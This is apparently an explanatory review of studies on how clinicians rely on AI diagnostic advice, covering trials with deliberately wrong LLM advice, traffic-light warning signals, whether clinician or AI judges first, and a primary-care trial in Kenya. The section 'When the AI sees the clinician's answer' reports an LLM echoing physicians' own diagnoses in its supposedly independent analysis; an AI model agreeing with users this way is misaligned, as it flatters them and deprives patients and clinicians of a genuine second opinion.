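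### Confidence as a reason to ask for help

The pathologists in Elmore's study wanted second opinions more often on slides they had misread, so their doubt gave some indication of their errors. The doubt of Teng's students gave no such indication after misleading explanations. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) warn in an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that misinformation undermines the feeling of uncertainty that prompts students to seek advice.

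The novice in the earlier worked example shows how much harm this could do. The novice makes 30 mistakes in 100 cases alone and 11 with the AI. In one scenario, the novice is more often unsure when wrong, and so asks a senior doctor about 60% of the wrong diagnoses and 20% of the right ones. The senior doctor corrects every mistake the novice asks about. In a second scenario, AI explanations make the novice equally confident about right and wrong diagnoses, so the novice asks about 20% of both.

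| Per 100 cases | Novice's mistakes | Requests for help | Mistakes left after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, doubt tracks errors | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| AI, doubt tracks errors | 11 | 24 | 4 |
| AI, doubt does not track errors | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Less accurate AI, doubt does not track errors | 29 | 20 | 23 |

With the accurate AI, patients are still better off than without it, but about half of the remaining mistakes go uncorrected because the novice no longer knows when to ask the senior doctor. With the less accurate AI, nearly twice as many mistakes remain as when the novice works alone. The novice alone is wrong slightly more often, but is unsure enough to take most of those mistakes to the senior doctor.

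If novices are equally confident in their right and wrong diagnoses, telling them to ask for help more readily would send more of both to the senior doctor. The proportion of mistakes among the requests would still equal the novices' overall error rate, so the senior doctor might do as well by choosing cases at random. A hospital therefore cannot rely on novices' self-reported confidence to decide which AI-assisted diagnoses need a second opinion.

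The experiments measured confidence, not whether people would have asked a colleague. A junior doctor who feels sure might still ask because the patient looks very ill or a supervisor expects it. Confidence over months of use may also differ from confidence in a single session.

Xu and colleagues propose that software request a second human opinion whenever the AI's suggestion substantially changes the user's first assessment, regardless of how sure the user feels. This would catch novices who abandon a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, but it would miss cases where the AI agrees with the novice's mistake. It also requires the novice to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A traffic-light display of the software's confidence would be another signal that doesn't depend on the novice's confidence, but its value depends on how well the software is calibrated.

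Supervision may also protect students without relying on their confidence. Ong and colleagues contrast Teng's trial with a study by Xin and colleagues, which followed 372 senior medical students who used AI under the supervision of experienced clinicians for 12 months. Students who engaged more with AI later reported understanding it better, and greater understanding was associated with higher critical thinking scores. But the students rated themselves in surveys, and their ratings could rise even if they were no better at recognising a wrong diagnosis.

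## Trials of AI training and warning signals

If clinicians cannot rely on their own doubt to decide which AI-assisted diagnoses to check, a hospital could teach them how AI systems go wrong, or use software to flag advice that looks doubtful. Much of the direct evidence on both approaches comes from randomised trials in Pakistan led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences. Every physician in these trials had already taken a course on using LLMs.

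### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run from June to August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use conventional resources, and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, an LLM then available in ChatGPT.

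The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see GPT-4o's recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases, and the other 22 to see them unaltered. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as identifiable by trained doctors. Three physicians graded the responses without knowing which group each came from.

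| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal summary service.

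The averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the physicians who saw errors also had three cases with unaltered advice. If their scores on those three were unaffected, an average loss of 14 points over six cases means an average loss of 28 points on the three flawed ones. Physicians who never opened the recommendations could not have been misled by them, so the loss among those who opened them may have been nearer 40 points, though both figures are rough.

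The size of the loss also depends on the scoring. Syfrah (2025), a site that reproduces trial registrations, lists up to 18 points for the top diagnosis and at most one for each plausible alternative, correct finding or useful next step. The "reasoning" score therefore mostly reflects whether the top diagnosis was right. In an earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the top diagnosis earned only two points. Physicians' top diagnoses became less accurate, so they would probably have lost points under either system, but perhaps fewer than 14 under the earlier one.

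### The missing untrained group

Both groups had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training did not eliminate the effect of wrong advice. Without an untrained group, it cannot show whether the training reduced that effect. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or more.

To find out whether training reduces the loss, researchers would have to add untrained physicians, expose some of them to the errors and compare their loss with that of the trained physicians. They would also need a larger trial. With 22 physicians in each of the four groups and scores as variable as in Qazi's trial, the margin of error around the difference between the two losses would be about eight points either way. A trial of that size would fail to detect a reduction in the loss from 14 points to seven more than half the time.

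An earlier trial by Qazi's team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also lacked an untrained group. All 58 physicians had taken the training. Those with access to GPT-4o scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. The talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) attributes this gain to "a structured AI literacy intervention". But the two groups differed only in access to GPT-4o, so the trial measured what the model adds for trained physicians. They might have gained nearly as much from it without the course.

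GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the training did not eliminate under-reliance either. However, the physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

The talk abstract also describes the 14-point loss as a drop relative to "unassisted physicians", although the comparison group had GPT-4o's unaltered advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians do better with the LLM than without it, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to allow it at all. Physicians whose advice was wrong in half of the cases still scored 73.3%, and they might have done worse without any AI. The 42.6% in the earlier trial suggests they may have, but the two trials tested different physicians, so their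 scores are not directly comparable.

General instruction about AI may bring only modest benefits, because a physician who learns that an LLM is wrong in one case out of ten still doesn't know which case. Distrusting all of its advice a little more lowers both *a* and *b*. To lower *b* alone, the physician has to recognise the particular error, which takes knowledge of the disease. In the autism study by Leroy and colleagues, clinical training, not a course on AI, seemed to protect against wrong suggestions.

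Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, with the largest gains among those who started out weakest. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that the AI changed their minds without recognizing whether the change helped. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it cannot show what effect the lecture had.

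Other kinds of training may work better. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice and a pause to reconsider whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's physiology. In these simulations, clinicians would practise finding errors and could learn which ones they had missed, as screening radiologists learn from cancers that appear later. None of the trials above compared such practice with a general course.

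### Wrong information from any source

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If so, the physicians would have lost about as many points if they had read the same errors in a textbook or a consultant's letter. Qazi and colleagues make the more specific claim that the loss was due to automation bias, meaning that the physicians deferred to the errors because they came from an automated system.

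The trial cannot show which of these readings is right because all of the inserted errors came from ChatGPT. It would need two control groups that received recommendations under the name of a human colleague, one with the same errors and one without. If the errors lowered physicians' scores as much under the colleague's name as under ChatGPT's, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. A larger drop under ChatGPT's name would be evidence of automation bias.

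Gaube's chest X-ray experiment supports the reply, because the label made no significant difference. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of Alzheimer's diagnosis, describes a study that also supports it. In that study, physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones.

Changing the label alone would not test whether an LLM's prose is more persuasive than a colleague's hurried note, even to a reader who does not know that a machine wrote it. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers would have to vary the writing as well as the label, perhaps by giving some physicians the same wrong diagnosis as a bare list.

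The best remedy may depend on why physicians follow wrong advice, although the patient is harmed either way. If physicians trust machines too much, it makes sense to teach them about machines. If any suggestion sways them, a course on LLMs would not address the cause, and asking them to commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice may help more. LLMs would still deserve particular attention, because an LLM can give the same wrong answer across a whole hospital, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the people who ask.

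### A traffic light for AI advice

A warning signal is meant to direct physicians' attention to the cases that need it, rather than make them warier in general. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. They randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six vignettes with or without the signal. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

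The physicians with the signal were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. They also saw a numerical rating and a coloured light for the recommendation in front of them. According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each produce a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average determines the light's colour.

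| Light | Average confidence of the three LLMs | Message to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests | Examine this advice critically |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% | Remain vigilant |
| Green | 100% | Standard warnings still apply |

Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. If two of the LLMs are 95% confident in a recommendation and the third is 50% confident, the average is 80% and the light is red. If the third is 70% confident, the average is about 87% and the light is orange. Very low confidence from one LLM can therefore trigger a warning, but moderately low confidence may not. The light turns green only if all three LLMs are 100% confident, so orange covers everything from advice that narrowly avoids a red light to advice that is nearly certain.

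The cut-off for red also compares test accuracy, which is measured by counting right answers, with the confidence rating an LLM gives when asked. This comparison makes sense only if the ratings are well calibrated. An LLM that rates nearly everything at 95% will rarely turn the light red, even if it is right only 80% of the time.

Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the interval includes an effect too small to matter. Comparing this gain with the 14-point loss in the first trial does not show how much of the loss from wrong advice the signal recovers. The second trial used a different LLM and different physicians, and nobody in it received error-free advice, so it did not measure the total loss.

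The signal's value in a hospital depends on which cases produced the gain in the trial, where half of the advice was wrong. If the signal worked as intended, physicians might have gained about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and lost nothing on the other three. In a hospital where 10% of the advice is wrong, they would then gain about 1.5 points overall. But if the signal simply made them more suspicious, they might have gained 20 points on the cases with flawed advice and lost five on the rest. The trial average would be nearly the same, but in the hospital they would lose 2.5 points overall. The trial result therefore needs to be broken down by whether the advice was right.

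The trial also tested the two additions together, so either could account for the gain. The accuracy figure seems less likely to explain it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that test scores may mean little to ordinary users and suggests simpler summaries of how a model is likely to perform. Physicians may understand a score on medical questions better than most people, but the score still contains no information about the patient they are assessing. In this trial, unless the figure was close to 50%, it made the advice look more reliable than it was.

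Experiments with other displays suggest that a signal has to vary with the quality of the advice to help people judge it. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence led participants to follow correct suggestions more often and incorrect ones less often. Questions posed by the AI had a similar effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a plain recommendation with a display that added explanations and separate advice for each type of data. With the fuller display, participants followed correct advice in 77.4% of trials, compared with 67.8% for the plain recommendation, but they overruled wrong advice in only 35.4%, compared with 43.8%. They made better decisions overall because the AI was right three times out of four, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong.

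### Errors that the checking models share

Errors were easier for the traffic light to catch in the trial than they would be in a hospital, because the researchers had inserted them and none of the three checking models had made them. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the checkers. When it rated an altered recommendation, it may have been rating a diagnosis it would not have given, which would make the mistake easier to notice. In a hospital, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own. If it misdiagnosed a patient because it misread the pattern of symptoms, it might well misread the pattern again when rating the answer.

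The other two LLMs come from different companies, but their errors may not be independent. In Zöller's comparison, LLMs were much more likely to share a wrong diagnosis with each other than with a physician. If all three checking models rate a wrong diagnosis highly, the physician sees an orange or even a green light beside it.

LLMs also share weaknesses. Cheng (2026), in *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*, reports that Rao and colleagues tested 21 LLMs on 29 vignettes. The LLMs did well at naming the final diagnosis but poorly at listing the possibilities early on, when a physician has little information and most needs to keep an open mind. This suggests that a panel of LLMs may be least useful as a check early in diagnosis, when the adviser is also least reliable, although the result does not show that the LLMs failed on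 the same cases.

Some errors begin before any LLM is involved. If a junior doctor mistakes a heart murmur for a normal heart sound and types "heart sounds normal", the adviser and all three checkers will work from the same false statement. Adding another LLM would not help, but a colleague who listened to the patient's chest might catch the mistake.

A signal that misses an error can be worse than no signal because it reassures the physician. In an invented example, an LLM gives wrong advice in ten of every 100 cases, and a physician without a signal catches three of those errors. With the signal, the physician catches 70% of the errors that get a red light but only 20% of the others. If the checking models miss four of the ten errors, the physician catches five. If they miss eight, the physician catches three, the same as without the signal, and if they miss all ten, the physician catches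 only two. The example leaves out red lights on correct advice, which would waste time and might lead the physician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Before buying such a system, a hospital could run the adviser on past cases with known diagnoses and count how many of the adviser's own errors turned the warning light red, which cannot be measured with inserted errors.

### Use over months and on real patients

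Each of Qazi's trials was a single session of about 75 minutes, or roughly 12 minutes per case. No patients were waiting, and the vignettes supplied the history, examination findings and first test results. On a shift, a doctor may have less time and be interrupted, and has to gather the findings that would reveal the AI's mistake. Neither trial tested whether training or the signal still helps under those conditions, or whether patients would benefit.

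A single session also cannot show how physicians respond to a warning they have seen hundreds of times. In a hospital, most warnings could be false alarms, because most of the AI's advice would be correct. *Professional role and hierarchy shape adherence to electronic alerts*, a study of alerts about unnecessary laboratory tests, found that clinicians complied less over time, which it interprets as alert fatigue. Residents complied with 9.6% of the alerts and heads of service with 19.9%. Doctors may take warnings about a wrong diagnosis more seriously than alerts about unnecessary tests. But if the pattern is similar, the most junior doctors would respond least to the warnings.

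A signal could also affect what junior doctors learn. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* encourages the use of confidence scores as a safeguard for young pathologists, but says their effect on training needs a dedicated long-term study. A trainee who checks the AI's advice only when the light is red would get little practice at finding the errors the light misses.

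## Experiments on whether the clinician or the AI judges first

One popular safeguard against automation bias is to have the clinician write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so that the AI gives a second opinion on an independent answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think a case through before they get help. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement depends on the clinician diagnosing first, and so does Xu and colleagues' proposal to bring in another person when the AI changes the user's mind.

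To find out whether the order matters, researchers need some clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis and others who answer after. Many studies lack the second group. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), for example, draws on seven clinical case studies in which every participant answered first.

### A trial of both orders

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, a customised version of GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

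The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the software and read its five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 in the AI-second group first wrote their answers using conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the software, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the software could also compare its answers with the physician's, criticise each diagnosis and discuss the case.

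| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). Neither group did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

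The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so part of that group's improvement may be due to taking a second look. After the physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. They already had full marks in 61 cases, so scores rose in about 60% of the rest. Fourteen physicians never asked the AI a follow-up question, but all of them changed something after reading its analysis.

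The trial provides little evidence about protection from wrong advice. The AI was usually right and the researchers inserted no errors, so anything that led physicians to adopt more of its suggestions would probably have raised their scores. Seeing the AI's answer first may have had that effect. Everett and colleagues suspect that its suggestions are more persuasive before a physician has finished assessing the case. If so, the order that led to better scores in this trial could lead to worse ones with a less accurate AI.

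### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

The AI-second procedure also affected the AI. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the case and the answers arrived in the same message. LLMs tend to agree with their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings that can reward agreement.

Everett and colleagues looked for this effect in 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. They counted how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three diagnoses that a physician in the AI-second group had initially proposed. When the AI had been given those diagnoses, its analysis included all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

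The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and it covers only two of the vignettes. The AI may also have listed a physician's diagnoses but ranked a different one first, so the overlap does not show how often it adopted a physician's mistake. But the difference is too large to attribute to chance. It means that physicians in the AI-first group got an independent opinion from the AI, while those in the AI-second group often did not. That, rather than the order itself, could account for some of the AI-first group's advantage.

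An AI that repeats the clinician's answer loses much of its value as a second opinion. Suppose the AI in the first worked example adopted the clinician's answer in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. Both would then be wrong in 13% of cases instead of 6%, and the clinician's final error rate would be 15.7% instead of 11.4%. If the diagnosis had only two options, the rule of disagreement would miss about twice as many errors.

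In the AI-second group, 97% of physicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. Some of them may have been reassured, without noticing, by recommendations that repeated their own ideas.

Developers could address this by having the software send the LLM only the case and store its answer before revealing the physician's answer. This separation is harder in a hospital, where the notes the LLM reads often contain the first doctor's suspicions. Even a list of the tests already ordered can reveal them.

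### Clinging to a first diagnosis

Clinicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice may defend it even when the AI is right. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) measured this in six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. Participants assessed knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or one of three kinds of endoscopy recording. They recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was right about 80% of the time in most of the experiments.

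The AI contradicted the participants in 27% of cases, and they kept their first diagnosis in 72% of those disagreements. Some of those diagnoses were right, but Cabitza and colleagues found that when the AI was right and a participant was wrong, the participant kept the wrong diagnosis more often than not. They call this tendency self-anchoring bias. Psychologists have also found that people often give their own opinion more weight than a human adviser's. Average accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points according to the paper's results, or two according to its abstract.

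In terms of the earlier formula, the pooled results imply that participants accepted a little over a third of the AI's correct corrections (*a*) and abandoned 15% to 20% of their right answers (*b*). In the eardrum experiment, both figures were around 50%, although those participants had also answered before seeing the AI's advice. Timing may explain some of the difference, because Hedman's participants may have forgotten their first answers by the time they saw the advice, while Cabitza's saw it just after answering. Cabitza's participants also included many specialists, who may have had better reasons to trust their own judgement.

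The results varied widely between tasks. The 12 radiologists who read knee scans accepted only about 15% of the AI's corrections that were right, and their accuracy barely changed. Seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays accepted roughly three-quarters of such corrections, and their accuracy rose by nine percentage points even though the AI was, on average, less accurate than they were. The X-ray result is very uncertain because it comes from only seven specialists and 12 images.

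Clinging does the most harm when the AI is accurate. The novice in the worked example accepts 95% of the AI's correct corrections and 90% of its wrong ones. Suppose that writing down a diagnosis first lowered those rates to 35% and 17%, close to Cabitza's results:

| Novice's final error rate | Accepts nearly everything | Clings to first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 10% of cases | 10.9% | 22.6% |
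| AI wrong in 30% of cases | 29.0% | 26.2% |

Sticking to the first diagnosis doubles the novice's errors with the accurate AI but prevents about three errors per 100 patients with the less accurate one. A hospital that requires clinicians to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's therefore gives up some of the AI's benefit for protection in case the AI is worse than expected.

Cabitza and colleagues also report that reliance on the AI was appropriate in only 28% of cases, but their measure is very strict. When the participant and the AI both gave the right diagnosis, reliance counted as appropriate only if the participant's confidence then rose, which was impossible for a doctor who was already certain.

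None of the six experiments had an AI-first group, so they cannot show that answering first caused participants to cling to their first answers. Doctors may give AI too little weight for other reasons. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one measure of accuracy, but AI assistance did not improve their average performance, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI advice only when clinicians are unsure. That could work for experts, but novices who are confident and wrong would not see the advice that could correct them.

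### Noticing that an AI has stopped working

Requiring clinicians to diagnose first might still be worthwhile if it helped them notice a failing AI. The randomised study *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026) tested this with heart sounds. Neely (2026) summarises its results in the commentary *A human in the loop is not a control*.

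According to Neely, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI while the researchers cut its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.

The physicians did not simply copy the AI, or they would have got everything wrong in the last block. The drop to 58% cannot be attributed to wrong advice alone, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block, which could have caused mistakes without any AI.

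Physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block they did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. Neely gives no margin of error, and with only 48 physicians in two groups, the 13-point gap could be largely chance. The order may also have had a real effect. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first could listen to the recording with a specific claim to check, and may have heard that it did not fit. Those who judged first and made a mistake may have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation.

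The study covers one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems would in practice. A gradual decline would probably be harder to notice, since each physician sees only a fraction of the cases. Neely recommends that organisations put known errors into the work people review and measure how many they catch. A hospital could estimate its own *b* this way under working conditions.

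### Example images as a check

Researchers have also tried giving clinicians something to check the AI against, without asking them to make their own diagnosis first. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested software that showed the AI's diagnosis of a chest X-ray beside four other X-rays that physicians had confirmed as showing the same condition (*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*). The physician could compare these with the patient's X-ray before accepting the diagnosis.

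Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each read 12 X-rays, three with the example images, three with a heat map, three with only the AI's diagnosis and three without AI. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

| Physicians' accuracy | X-rays the AI got right | X-rays the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
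| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% |

Seeing the examples as well as the AI's diagnosis made physicians slightly more accurate when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. Wrong advice did not make them less accurate than they were without AI, perhaps because the X-rays the AI misdiagnosed were hard for physicians too.

The examples may have been of limited value because all four showed the condition the AI had suggested. They could help a physician see a resemblance but not decide between two conditions that look alike. Images of the most likely alternatives might make wrong suggestions easier to spot, especially for a novice who doesn't know what else to consider.

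### Evidence from 52 studies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to their abstract, which Fitton (2025) posted on a health information forum, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely achieve full complementarity, which means outperforming both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion article by a hospital physician in the Hindustan Times, gives figures that seem to come from the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams did better than both the clinician and the AI working alone.

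Research on LLMs has produced similar findings. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials, found that clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians with AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, though the estimate was very imprecise.

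Liu's analysis also found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Clinicians who commit to a judgement may cling to it and reject corrections they would otherwise have accepted, which could explain the difference. But an average over many studies does not show which order does less harm when the AI is wrong. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, perhaps because they started with more errors to correct, but this does not show that they were better at recognising wrong advice.

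Answering first may also bring clinicians closer to the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, when physicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, their final diagnosis and the AI's were both right or both wrong in at least 85% of cases. Physicians who used the AI throughout agreed with it less often and were no less accurate. They may have treated the AI as a source of ideas, whereas a diagnosis shown after physicians have made their own can look like a verdict. Whether clinicians keep their first answer therefore seems to depend on the task, the people and how the software presents its advice, as well as on who judges first.

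### Uses for a recorded first diagnosis

Recording a clinician's diagnosis before showing the AI's advice can be useful even if it does not improve the final diagnosis. If the software stores both diagnoses, then once the true ones are known, a hospital can count how often clinicians changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one after seeing the advice, and how often they changed a right one to a wrong one. A supervisor can also see what a junior doctor thought before getting help.

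Both uses depend on the doctor making the first diagnosis independently. A junior doctor who has already asked a chatbot on a phone can enter its answer as their own, and a busy junior doctor may type "chest infection" just to unlock the AI's advice.

In Everett's trial, cases also took 57 seconds longer on average when physicians judged before seeing the AI's opinion than when they saw it first, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to a shift of 20 patients.

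## Trials in clinics and screening programmes

Trials in working clinics involve real patients and only the AI's own errors, unlike the experiments that used deliberately wrong advice. They can show whether patients do better when clinicians have AI advice. They show less about over-reliance, because the AI gives wrong advice for few patients and the effects are hard to detect in average outcomes.

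### A randomised trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2025 trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no senior doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to a record system with a built-in LLM assistant, AI Consult, and 51 to the same system without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

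AI Consult runs on GPT-4o and automatically checks what the officer types. An earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), describes its three signals. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell the officer may open, and red opens a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can still ignore the advice. AI Consult therefore gives a second opinion on the officer's work, but not an independent one, because it uses the officer's notes.

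The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not show that AI prevented treatment failures.

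The raw and adjusted figures probably point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 with AI and 585 without. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
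| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the combined total looks worse for AI because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. A few busy officers with many failures could distort the raw totals in the same way. The trial's model allowed for differences between clinics and between officers. Its estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because such a model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another.

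The results are compatible with an effect between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Treatment failure is also an insensitive measure of diagnostic quality, because many infections seen in clinics clear up within two weeks whatever the officer diagnoses.

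A panel of family physicians rated 2,000 of the records. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reflects these ratings and not the main outcome. When the researchers counted specific decisions, they found little improvement. Officers with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some of the AI's own writing.

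OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### How officers responded to 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. The physicians rated the AI's advice, then judged whether the officer had been right to follow or ignore it.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
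|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The advice was good in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's choice justified in only 284 cases.

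Most of the 716 unjustified choices must have involved under-reliance. Even if the panel objected to every choice on the 82 neutral or unsafe alerts, and to every case in which the officer followed the advice fully, there would still be 439 cases in which an officer wrongly disregarded some or all of a good recommendation. Officers ignored only 232 alerts outright, so they must have acted on part of the advice in many of the 439 cases. Over-reliance on unsafe advice can account for at most 42 cases.

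These totals do not show how officers handled the 42 unsafe alerts, which *b* would measure. If officers treated those alerts like the rest, they followed about 32 of them at least in part.

The panel's verdict may be too harsh on the officers. The physicians worked from the record, which may not mention that a patient refused a test or could not pay for it. Some red alerts may also have concerned gaps in the notes, since Korom and colleagues designed the tool to raise one when vital signs were missing. Skipping a blood pressure reading is a different mistake from sticking with a wrong diagnosis. The review also does not cover cases in which the officer was wrong and the AI showed green.

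### Harmful advice in earlier records

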